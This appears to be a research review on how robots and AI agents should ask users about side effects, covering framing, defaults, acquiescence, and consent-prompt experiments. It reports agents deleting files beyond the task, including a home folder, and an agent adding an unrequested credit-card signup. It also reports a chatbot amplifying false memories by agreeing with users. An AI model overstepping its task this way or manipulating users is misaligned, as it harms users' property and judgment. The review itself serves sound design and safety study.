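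A "don't know" option is more attractive for side-effect questions than for polls, even if some users choose it out of laziness. A pollster who offers it loses some real opinions and ends up with a smaller sample. An agent that offers it sometimes gets no permission and has to take a slower route, but an agent that leaves it out may delete a colleague's contract because the user guessed.

The survey percentages don't carry over to homes and offices. A survey respondent has nothing at stake, while a user may take more care because the folder is theirs, or less because the question is holding up their work. But even in the least favourable surveys, most people did not take a side on a law they had never heard of.

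### Putting a price on an unfamiliar change

Economists have run into a similar problem with the environment. Cleaner lakes aren't sold on a market, so researchers describe an imaginary one and ask people what they would pay for a cleaner lake, a method called contingent valuation. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) reviewed how well it works in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. The method had become more prominent after a US court ruled in 1989 that such surveys could count in claims for environmental damage. Fischhoff (2005) calls the debate that followed "acrimonious".

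If people already had a value for clean lakes in mind, they should be willing to pay more to clean more lakes. Kahneman and Knetsch asked Toronto residents what they would pay to keep up fishing by cleaning the lakes in one small area of Ontario. The amount was almost as high as for all the lakes in the province. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which a small area provides nearly as well as a large one. Gregory and colleagues suggest instead that people care about the lakes but have no dollar value for them in mind.

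An experiment on causes of death supports their explanation. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a death from a given cause was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. For a death caused by alcohol, the average multiples were 0.91 and 0.89, or $910,000 and $8,900. If people had a dollar value in mind, the second group's multiple should have been about 100 times the first group's. Yet the two groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse, with a correlation of 0.94 across 34 causes.

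So people can be sure which of two things matters more to them without any sense of how much either matters. This suggests that an agent should trust a user's ranking ("I mind more about the rug than the hall floor") more than a number ("I would accept a 10% chance of a stain"). But rankings also depend on how the question is asked. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

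Slovic's explanation is that people making a straight choice favour whichever consideration is easiest to defend, which here is saving lives. A user choosing between "keep everyone's files" and "free up storage" may keep the files for the same reason. If the agent asked how much storage would justify deleting one old draft, the same user might be willing to delete it.

Where a real market exists, contingent valuation surveys produce values that roughly match market prices, and different ways of valuing the same environmental resource agree to within about 50%. Gregory and colleagues count these results in the method's favour but give more weight to its failures. For example, people demand much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. In one air-quality study, 35% of respondents refused to name a price or said zero, although they reported elsewhere that they valued the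 improvement strongly. An agent could similarly misread users if it took a dismissed question to mean that they did not care.

Gregory and colleagues want survey designers to work like architects, helping people build a value, rather than like archaeologists uncovering one. Designers would find out which aspects of a change matter to people, ask about each one separately and then combine the answers. Gregory and colleagues cite evidence that people who give a single overall judgment use less of the information than they think they do. A home robot using this method would ask who is in the house and what could get through the door before asking whether the door may stay open.

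That takes longer, and people will not sit through an interview every time a robot has to open a door. Users also don't have to put a price on anything, which removes one of the main difficulties in the environmental studies. A hall is also much more familiar than the lakes of Ontario. Gregory and colleagues place goods on a scale from groceries, which people buy all the time, to wilderness, which they never buy. Carpets and doors belong near the grocery end, while permissions in a shared workspace are further toward wilderness, at least for nonexperts.

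The neglect of quantity seems more likely to carry over, particularly to software. A person asked about "the old files" may give the same answer for 20 files as for 2,000, much as the Toronto residents gave similar answers for a few lakes and for all of them. None of these studies tested questions about files, but a researcher could vary the number of files in the request and see whether people approve less often as the number rises.

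### When the robot's question has a right answer

Robots also ask people about plain facts, such as where the robot is or what shape a block has. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso studied such questions in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (2009), and in 2012 they reported two experiments on what a robot should include in them. They were interested in bystanders, who have not been following the robot's work and may not understand its situation or its question.

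The robot could add four kinds of information to its request for help: a description of its surroundings, its best guess, how uncertain it was, and what its sensors had picked up. In the first experiment, people worked on a block-building task with a toy robot that asked about shapes. In the second, a real mobile robot asked where it was. A hidden person controlled the robot in both experiments. The same combination of information produced the most accurate answers in both, and it did better than the combination that experts on human-robot interaction had predicted would be best.

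The background information a robot gives affects whether people answer its questions correctly, and specialists can't reliably judge which information helps. This is a reason to test the wording of side-effect questions on ordinary users.

Rosenthal and colleagues could mark answers right or wrong because they asked about facts, such as a block's shape or a robot's location. "May I leave the hall door open?" has no single correct answer, since two owners with identical cats can disagree and both be right. But the judgment depends on facts, such as how long the door will stay open and whether it leads to the street. A comprehension test could mark users' understanding of those facts and leave the final judgment to them.

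If a robot says "I think this is a cube", a person can look at the block and correct it, but if it asks about permission and says "I think you won't mind the door being open", there is nothing to look at. A user without a settled view may adopt the robot's guess, as Labour voters adopted their party's supposed position on an imaginary law. No experiment described here tested this. Until one does, it seems safer for the robot to state its guesses about facts but not its guesses about the user's wishes.

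### Teaching the other side a new concept

The user can also know about something the robot has no concept of, such as the cat. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can add missing concepts to its model when an expert mentions them.

Their example is a farming agent that grows barley and knows about grain varieties, fertiliser, soil and rain. One year the crop comes out deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no concept of fungus and did not know it could apply fungicide. More harvests would probably not have taught it about either one.

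The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which it calculates as follows:

*EU*(*a* | *e*) = sum over all outcomes *s* of Pr(*s* | *a*, *e*) × *R*(*s*)

Here *a* is an action, *e* is what the agent has observed so far, Pr is the probability of an outcome and *R* is how good that outcome is. The sum covers only outcomes that the agent can describe. Before the neighbour spoke, none of these outcomes included a fungus, so the agent could calculate the sum correctly and still choose badly. Afterwards, it adds fungus to its description of the world and fungicide to its list of actions, and works out how both affect the harvest. It changes its existing model as little as it can while allowing for anything the evidence shows to be possible. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the agent learned the best plan even when it started out unaware of factors critical to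 that plan.

If a householder answered "yes, once the cat is in the bedroom", a household robot with this ability could learn that there is a cat, that open doors matter to cats and that it can wait. But Innes and colleagues assume that the expert knows the whole problem and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. A householder who has forgotten about the cat does not meet that assumption. Innes and colleagues also study an agent that makes one-off decisions, whereas a cleaning robot takes a long series of steps.

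The same formula shows what goes wrong when the user is unaware of a side effect. Suppose an owner values a cleaner hall at 1 and losing the cat at −200, and the cat has a 2% chance of slipping out. If she does not think of the cat, her sum is 1 and she says yes. If she does, it is 1 − 0.02 × 200 = −3 and she says no. Her values are the same in both cases, but she counted different outcomes. The numbers are invented, but rare and serious side effects will often follow this pattern, because the everyday benefit comes to mind first.

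Like the neighbour, a robot could therefore supply the missing concept. For the cat's owner, one sentence would probably be enough: "Pets or small children could get out while the door is open." The robot only needs to know what can happen when a door is open, because the owner already knows that she has a cat and how much it matters to her.

The edit history is a harder case. The agent can explain that colleagues will be able to read paragraphs the user has deleted, which the user had not considered. But the user may not know how much they mind. They would then have to construct a preference on the spot, with the instability that Slovic describes. An explanation therefore helps most when the new concept leads to something the user already cares about. Here the agent might do better to ask, "Is there anything in the deleted text that you would not want your colleagues to read?"

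The agent also has to decide which concepts to mention. The expert in Innes and colleagues' model knows everything about the problem but does not know exactly what the learner is missing. An agent is in a worse position because it has gaps in its own knowledge and can't see the user's. If it listed every possible consequence of an open door, including dust and a higher heating bill, the user would overlook the risk of the cat getting out. But people can remember relevant past events, whereas the farming agent cannot go back and check earlier harvests for fungus. An owner who hears about pets and doors may remember that the cat got out last spring.

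### Questions that change the judgment

If people form some of their preferences while answering, whoever asks the questions helps to form them. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that when a doctor explains the options and leaves the decision to the patient, the explanation helps to create the preference the patient then reports, even though the doctor may seem neutral. MacLean concludes that doctors should influence patients consciously and without dominating them, which takes more conversation than usual.

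*Robot* (Jackson and Williams, 2018) tested whether a robot's question can shift what people consider acceptable. Sixty people recruited online imagined a robot with some basic ethical training, standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. They rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Then 31 participants imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one. The other 29 imagined the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

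People who had read the question about destruction became more accepting of destruction than the comparison group did. Jackson and Williams report a Bayes factor of about 107 for the change in participants' own judgments, meaning the data were about 107 times as likely if the question had an effect as if it had none. The Bayes factor for participants' beliefs about the robot's judgment was about 9,400. A robot that asks which thing to destroy appears to have already decided that destruction is acceptable, and listeners seem to partly adopt that view.

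The experiment did not establish what participants were thinking. Jackson and Williams suggest that participants may have decided that the computers were not important after all, or that the robot's maker had a good reason to let it destroy things. Participants only read about the robot and did not interact with one. They also imagined giving the order themselves, while a side-effect question is about something the user did not ask for. A direct question such as "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?" might have the opposite effect, and Jackson and Williams planned to test that.

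People don't accept everything that a robot's question implies. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment where interviewers asked witnesses about objects that had not been in the scene they saw. When a human asked, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of people given no false information, but a small robot following the same script had no such effect. However, witnesses can check a question against their memory, while someone asked for the first time whether colleagues may read an edit history has nothing comparable to check it against.

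Agents can avoid the implication that Jackson and Williams found by asking whether a side effect is acceptable before asking which one the user prefers. "Should I move the blue vase or the green one?" implies that moving a vase is fine, so a user who wants both left alone has to reject the question. The agent could instead ask, "Is it all right to move a vase, or should I go around?", which presents refusal as an ordinary answer.

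None of the experiments in this section asked about a side effect whose consequence people had not considered, then checked whether they changed their answers after learning about it. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by recruiting pet owners and asking half of them only whether a robot may leave the hall door open. The other half would get the same question with a sentence about what could get out. Afterwards, everyone would watch a video of a cat leaving through the door and say whether they stood by their answer. Researchers could directly estimate the rate of mistaken approvals from the share of yes answers that people took back, and compare the two groups to see how many of those mistakes the added sentence can prevent.

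## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A sentence about what could get through the door gives the cat's owner a fact she had not considered. But her answer can also change when the same facts are worded differently, which psychologists call a framing effect.

Most framing experiments are about diseases, groceries or cookie notices, not robots. The reworded door questions below illustrate which way each effect should push an owner's answer, but nobody has tested them on pet owners.

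### Gains and losses

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would certainly die under the first. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. The usual explanation is that people avoid risk when they think about gains and take risks to escape a sure loss.

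Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found the effect again, at about half its original size (0.60 standard deviations instead of 1.13). A designer should expect wording to shift users' answers, but by less than 50 percentage points.

For example, a robot might be able to clean half the hall with the door shut. With the door open, it has a 50% chance of cleaning the whole hall and a 50% chance of cleaning none of it because the cat runs out and the robot has to stop. Saying "With the door shut, I will get half the hall clean" should lead more owners to keep the door shut. Saying "With the door shut, I will leave half the hall dirty" makes the same choice sound like a sure loss, so more owners should risk opening the door. The effect of the wording might be small, since the cat's escape is a loss in both versions and matters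 far more than the dirt.

Testing such wordings on a language model may not show designers how the wordings will affect people. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev, an AI decision model, chose the certain option 100% of the time in the gain version of such a problem and 97% of the time in the loss version. Framing strongly affected the probabilities Jev reported but hardly affected its choices, so a designer who looked only at the choices would conclude that the wording was harmless.

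### Two descriptions of one fact

Framing also affects judgments that don't involve a gamble. In 1988, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated minced beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference was smaller among people who had tasted the beef.

A robot could tell its owner, "On 98 of the last 100 cleanings, no pet got out," or "On 2 of the last 100 cleanings, a pet got out." More owners should say yes to the first wording. The wording should matter less to an owner who has often watched the robot work with the door open, because she can rely on her own experience. A user whom an agent asks about a permanent deletion for the first time has only the description to go on.

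### What happens if the user does nothing

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does not choose. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% stayed donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when there was no default and they had to choose. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, although the effect varied widely between studies.

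For the door, the two versions might be "I'll leave the hall door open unless you object" and "I'll keep the hall door shut unless you tell me to open it." The first should leave the door open more often, because some owners will go along with it and others won't hear it. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked, which is the safer default when an owner doesn't answer.

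Telling users about a default may not weaken its effect. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues report in *Transparent by choice* that people complied more with digital defaults when they were told about them.

Cookie notices are the closest thing to a large field test of permission prompts. The experiments in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) involved more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More of them accepted tracking when offered a simple choice between accepting and declining than when they had to allow each use separately. Berens, Bohlender and Dietmann (2023) showed cookie notices to 521 people and found that more accepted when the "accept" option stood out than when the "reject" option did. The wording of the "reject" option also mattered, whether the option was a button or a link.

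In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to vary the notices people saw on ordinary websites. The most effective manipulative design they tried was hiding the other options behind an extra click. An agent's prompt with the buttons "Allow" and "More options" has the same flaw, because the user has to click twice to refuse.

People who dismiss a cookie notice usually want to get to the page and have little at stake, so how often they accept cookies doesn't predict how often users would let an agent delete files. But a user whose agent has stopped halfway through a task is also in a hurry to get on with it.

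### The tendency to say yes

Some people tend to answer yes regardless of what a question asks, which *Who's a yea-sayer?* (2022) calls acquiescence. In a well-known 1981 demonstration by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a comparable group agreed with the reverse. The two figures add up to 117%, so roughly one person in six would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

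If an owner automatically says yes to a cleaning robot's questions, "May I leave the hall door open?" results in an open door, and "Should I keep the hall door shut?" results in a shut one. The second wording doesn't make the owner think any harder, but a mistaken yes now refuses permission instead of granting it, which usually means only that the robot cleans less or takes longer.

Some reversed questions don't work. If the robot asks, "Would it be a problem if I left the door open?", the owner gives permission by answering no. An owner who says "yeah, fine" is also giving permission, but the robot will record a refusal. The robot should repeat what it is about to do before doing it, especially when it asks questions aloud.

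### Requests that look like licence agreements

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more a dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that people click through when they install software, the more often users accepted it.

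Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help page as signs of whether users were thinking about the request. They conclude that politeness probably has a small positive effect, as social psychologists would expect, but that a stronger effect hides it. People have learned to accept anything that looks like a licence agreement, and an unusual dialog interrupts the habit. The section "What happens when the questions keep coming" explains how such habits form.

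In the legal style, the door question might read: "By selecting Accept, you authorise the device to maintain the entrance in an open position for the duration of the cleaning cycle." A plainer version would be: "I'd like to leave the hall door open while I clean. It's up to you." The legal version is harder to understand but would probably be approved more often, so a designer who judged prompts by their approval rate would choose the worse one.

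The people in this experiment had chosen to use a privacy tool, so they may have been more careful than most. The experiment also measured consent, not comprehension, so some people who refused the polite version may have understood it no better than those who accepted the legal one.

### When asking implies permission

Users can also infer from a question what the robot is willing to do. Jackson and Williams give the example of a person who tells a robot to run over Sean. The robot knows two people called Sean and asks which one. Normally, someone who asks "which one?" is ready to act on the answer, so the robot seems willing to run over at least one of them.

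A robot may have a rule against hurting people and still ask which person it should run over. In the systems that Jackson and Williams describe, the software asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any other part checks whether the action is acceptable. Even if the robot later refuses to run over Sean Bailey, it has not said that running people over is wrong.

The 2018 experiment about destroying a computer improved on an earlier one by adding a comparison group. In the earlier version, everyone read about a harmful order and their ratings then rose, but people may change an answer simply because someone asks them twice. The 2018 comparison group also gave two sets of ratings and read a clarifying question, so neither the repetition nor the presence of a question can explain the difference between the groups.

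The large Bayes factors from that experiment measure how strong the evidence is, not how far opinions moved. A second analysis, which adjusted for each person's first rating, gave weaker but still strong support for an effect of question type. The data were about 31 times as likely with such an effect as without one for people's own judgments, and 1,570 times as likely for the judgments they attributed to the robot.

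Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, repeated the experiment with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In the first video, Pepper told a person that an experiment had been running on one of the computers all night, so viewers knew the computers mattered. In the second, the person asked Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and Pepper asked whether to do this to the left or the right one.

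The 58 participants started out firmly against knocking over a computer. Ratings then rose by about one standard deviation more among those who saw the harmful order than in the comparison group, both for participants' own views and for the views they attributed to Pepper. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from half a standard deviation to more than one and a half. Participants only watched someone else give the order, so the shift does not depend on people justifying their own request.

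Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the result might instead come from the commands, which also differed between the two groups. Hearing a colleague casually ask a robot to knock over a computer might make the act seem acceptable, whatever the robot says next.

They later ran an experiment that kept the order the same. Eighty people watched a man or woman alone in an office ask Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asked whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it said that it could not steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible, with a Bayes factor of about 19, so the robot's reply made a difference. But nobody rated the theft before hearing the reply, so the refusal may have strengthened people's objections rather than the question weakening them.

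All these experiments concern obvious wrongs, whereas side effects are usually less clearly wrong. An owner who is asked "May I leave the hall door open?" might infer that the manufacturer has found open doors to be safe, or she might become alert to a risk. Researchers would have to compare her view of open doors before and after the question to find out which.

### Whether robots sway people less than humans do

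The wording of a robot's question would matter less if people discounted what robots say. The best-known evidence that they do is *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (Bethel, Eakin and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with 101 people. False details misled witnesses when a human interviewer mentioned them, but not when a small humanoid robot called NAO did. According to Mississippi State University, the researchers had even told the human interviewers to be as robotic as possible.

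Bilge Mutlu, a robotics researcher who was not involved, suggested that people missed the robots' cues because they were unfamiliar with robots. If he is right, the protection may have weakened since 2013.

More recent results with chatbots are less reassuring. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then asked most of them 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

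| How people met the misleading questions | False memories, out of five possible |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% |
| Online form | 21.6% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that confirmed and elaborated on answers | 36.4% |

The online form doubled the rate of false memories even though it had no interviewer, so a misleading question can create false memories without a person asking it. The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly in how many false memories they produced, but the chatbot that confirmed people's answers produced significantly more than either. Those false memories were just as common a week later.

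Researchers had instructed that chatbot to agree with people, and many assistants politely do something similar. If an owner agrees to leave the door open and the robot replies, "Great, the hall is safe to leave open," the reply makes her guess sound like a fact. The robot could instead say, "All right, I'll leave it open until 3 o'clock," which confirms the plan without saying it is safe.

A robot's appearance may not matter much. *Do not fear your robot overlords* describes two experiments in which people read a misleading witness statement that a robot had supposedly prepared. The statement misled them equally whether the robot looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between.

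Research on conformity helps explain when robots influence people. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors 37% of the time, although they were almost always right when they answered alone. Two later teams replaced the actors with robots and found no such effect.

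Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the task was too easy. They had 30 people play a game with three small robots in which players chose the picture that best matched a word such as "irony", and several pictures were reasonable answers. In six of the 20 rounds, the robots all chose a different picture from the participant. Participants who could see the robots' choices switched to them in 29% of those rounds, while participants who could not see them switched in 6%. In the one round where everybody found the same picture obvious, nobody switched.

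Most participants said afterwards that they had trusted the robots because of their intelligence or their number. That trust was easy to lose. Participants who had followed the robots to a right answer followed them again at the next opportunity 55% of the time, compared with 29% after a wrong answer.

So a robot probably won't sway an owner who knows that her cat bolts through open doors, but an agent may sway a user who has no opinion about edit histories. That user also doesn't get the feedback that players in Salomons and colleagues' study got after every round. If a colleague reads a deleted paragraph in the edit history without mentioning it, the user may never learn that the agent's suggestion was bad.

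*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites research in which children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. This matters in homes because a household robot may well ask whoever is in the room, including children. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites evidence that people mainly follow a robot's advice when the decision seems to have little impact, and leaving a door open for 20 minutes seems like that kind of decision.

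### Whether any wording is neutral

Wording the question so that it favours neither answer may help. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) provides useful question wordings to compare, although it tested them on language models, not people. The table applies some of them to the door example and adds a reversed question. The last column is a prediction based on the effects described above.

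| Form | Door question | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "May I leave the hall door open?" | Towards open |
| Agreement | "Do you agree that I can leave the hall door open?" | Towards open |
| Negated agreement | "Don't you agree that I can leave the hall door open?" | Towards open, and a bare "no" is ambiguous |
| Reversed | "Should I keep the hall door shut?" | Towards shut |
| Two options | "Should I leave the hall door open or keep it shut?" | Depends on the order |

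The two-option form has the best supporting evidence. When Schuman and Presser asked people to choose between individuals and social conditions as the cause of crime, 46% chose individuals, compared with the 60% who agreed with the one-sided statement. The owner can't answer "open or shut?" with an automatic yes, so she at least has to take in both options.

Adding "or not" to a question changes the answers much less. Schuman and Presser found that asking people whether they "favour or oppose" something gave much the same results as asking whether they favour it. But answers changed when the question included an argument for the other side. For the door, the question might be "Should I leave the hall door open, so that I finish sooner, or keep it shut, so that no pets get out?" This wording is more informative, but the designer has to pick the arguments, and a different pair would produce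 different answers.

A neutral layout would not produce an even split. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, people given no default chose to donate almost as often as those who had to opt out. Berens and colleagues found no significant difference between notices that highlighted "accept" and notices that treated both options alike. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative design. Some of them surely wanted to accept, while others wanted the notice to go away, and even with a neutral layout, their choices don't distinguish the two groups.

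The wording of a question always pushes users somewhat toward one answer, so a designer has to decide whether wrongly allowing a side effect is worse than wrongly refusing it. An ordinary yes-or-no question is good enough if the robot can undo the side effect in a minute, but if the loss could be permanent, as with a cat or a contract, both the wording and the default should favour refusal.

Designers can also measure how much the wording matters by asking one group of owners "May I leave the hall door open?" and a similar group "Should I keep the hall door shut?" If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second would let the robot leave the door open, then at least a fifth of owners are giving an answer that depends on the question. That would suggest that many of them are forming a preference on the spot, and that better information would help more than better phrasing. If the gap is close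 to zero, the wording probably isn't the problem, though every owner may still have overlooked a side effect, such as the cat getting through the open door.

### Experiments with agents in 2026

Studies of permission prompts for software agents have mostly varied things other than wording. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took people through a simulated day with an assistant that proposed 18 actions. All groups read the same descriptions of those actions and differed only in which actions led to a prompt.

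*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared two ways of presenting the same facts to volunteers who approved or denied an agent's requests. One group of 20 saw the agent's earlier actions in chronological order, while another group of 20 saw them linked to the consequence they would have together. Because only the arrangement differed, a difference in approval rates would suggest that presentation affected the decisions, though a study this small could reliably detect only a large difference.

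A larger experiment tested what happens after the user has answered. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then received three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a plan might let the user install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but have it delivered in two weeks when they needed it within one.

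People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the plans, compared with 81 seconds for people whose assistant had asked nothing. They also accepted more of the faulty plans unchanged (52% compared with 39%). They were more satisfied with the assistant and felt that it understood them better, but they did not report trusting it more.

They were also worse at catching mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with a mistake on one of those topics and 43% of plans with a mistake elsewhere. When they could request changes, they pointed out 23% of the mistakes on those topics and 37% of the others.

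This is partly because the assistant picked a preference at random where it had not asked, so those parts of the plan suited people less well and gave them more reason to object. That does not explain as easily the mistakes people failed to point out. But when Zheng and colleagues later showed people the mistakes and asked whether they had noticed them, the difference in their answers between the two kinds of mistake was small enough to be due to chance.

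The assistant in this experiment asked about preferences, not permission. If questions about side effects work the same way, an owner who has just discussed the hall door with her robot may be less likely to notice that its plan keeps the door open until evening. The robot could include the time in its question: "May I leave the hall door open until 6 o'clock, including while you are out?"

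## Describing consequences so that a nonexpert can judge them

Adding a time to the question about the hall door helps because the owner knows what an open door is and what could happen if it stays open. A nonexpert who has to approve a computer command usually doesn't know what the command does or what could result, so the agent has to describe the change in terms the user can judge.

### Four levels of description

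An agent can describe the same request at four levels: the command it will run, the action that the command performs, the effect on the surroundings, and what that effect means for the user. For the shared folder, the four descriptions might be:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Command | `find /shared/team -type f -atime +730 -delete` |
| Action | Delete every file in the team folder that nobody has opened for two years |
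| Effect on the surroundings | 200 files disappear for everyone who uses the folder. Other people created 40 of them, and there is no backup. |
| Meaning for the user | If a colleague still needs one of those 40 files, such as the signed contract, nobody will be able to get it back. |

A user who is shown one level of description may fail to infer the next. Someone who sees only the command has to know what "-atime" and "-delete" do. Someone who sees only the action may assume that "delete" affects only their own copy. The third description rules out that mistake, but the user may still not connect "40 files" with a contract.

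The question about the door has the same four levels: a signal to a motor, an opening door, a door that stands open to the street for 20 minutes, and an escaped cat. Most householders, if they stop to think, can work out from the opening door that the cat could escape, but few nonexperts could do the same with the command in the table.

The agent can write the first three descriptions from its own records. The fourth depends partly on the user, because the agent may see a contract among the files without knowing whether anyone still needs it. The agent can link the effect to things people commonly care about, such as other people's work, money or privacy, and let the user decide how much the effect matters.

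Agents that operate websites have the same problem, though they click instead of running commands. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users. The failures they consider include buying the wrong item or quantity and sending a message to the wrong person. A user who is asked "May I click Submit?" cannot spot either mistake.

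Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list twelve problems that people and agents face in understanding each other. Two directly concern side effects: how the agent conveys what it is about to do, and how it reports changes it has already made. In their example of the first, which is close to the shared folder example, an agent that manages storage deletes files that nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents that the user had meant to review. In their example of the second, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better price. These are illustrations, not measurements, but they show why reporting a permanent change afterwards is a poor substitute for describing it beforehand.

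### Why nobody can judge "python3 setup.py"

Many coding agents still ask users to approve individual commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of such agents misusing file access, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to cause it, and 83 identify a weakness not yet shown to cause damage.

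In 31 of the reports, an uninformative approval prompt was one of the causes. In one of these, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". This command runs whatever program is in the file setup.py, which might install a useful tool or erase a folder. The command looks the same in both cases, so even an expert can't judge it without opening the file and following everything the program does.

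Many commands can also have the same effect. A user who has learned to watch for "rm", a common command for deleting files, will miss several others that delete files. Small details can also change what a command does. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~), but a bare tilde in a command stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

The harm often reached further than the user would have guessed from the task. In 42% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed for impact, it extended beyond the project the agent was working on, for example to system settings or personal files. Among cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a task that went well, so these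 figures don't measure the risk of an ordinary request.

Software professionals have this problem too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Interviewees understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but were much less sure what the agent did out of view. One had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

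Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 32% said they check which file the request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. Respondents also considered the type of action, with 69% less willing to allow deleting files than other requests and 23% saying they would never allow it. This is a sensible rule of thumb for people who can't trace every effect, but it would make them refuse harmless deletions and might not help with "python3 setup.py", which doesn't look like a deletion.

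### An experiment with consequence statements

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether people make better decisions when the prompt describes the action's effect. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. But the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to hold back, which nobody could learn from the request alone.

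The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log added the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence just above the buttons.

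For report.csv, the ledger's statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," followed by an explanation that the agent would send this file to the auditor. The statement did not label the request a violation, so reviewers had to compare the consequence with the restriction themselves. They could also open the log entries behind the statement. By design, a separate program records the agent's actions, so the statement does not rely on the agent's own account.

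After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. That produced 960 decisions, 240 for each interface.

| Interface | Mistaken approvals | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
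| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Mistaken approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last. Most of that drop, 22.5 points, came from giving people more information. The log was also the first interface to show the original restriction, so some of its benefit may have come from reminding people of the rule rather than from the history.

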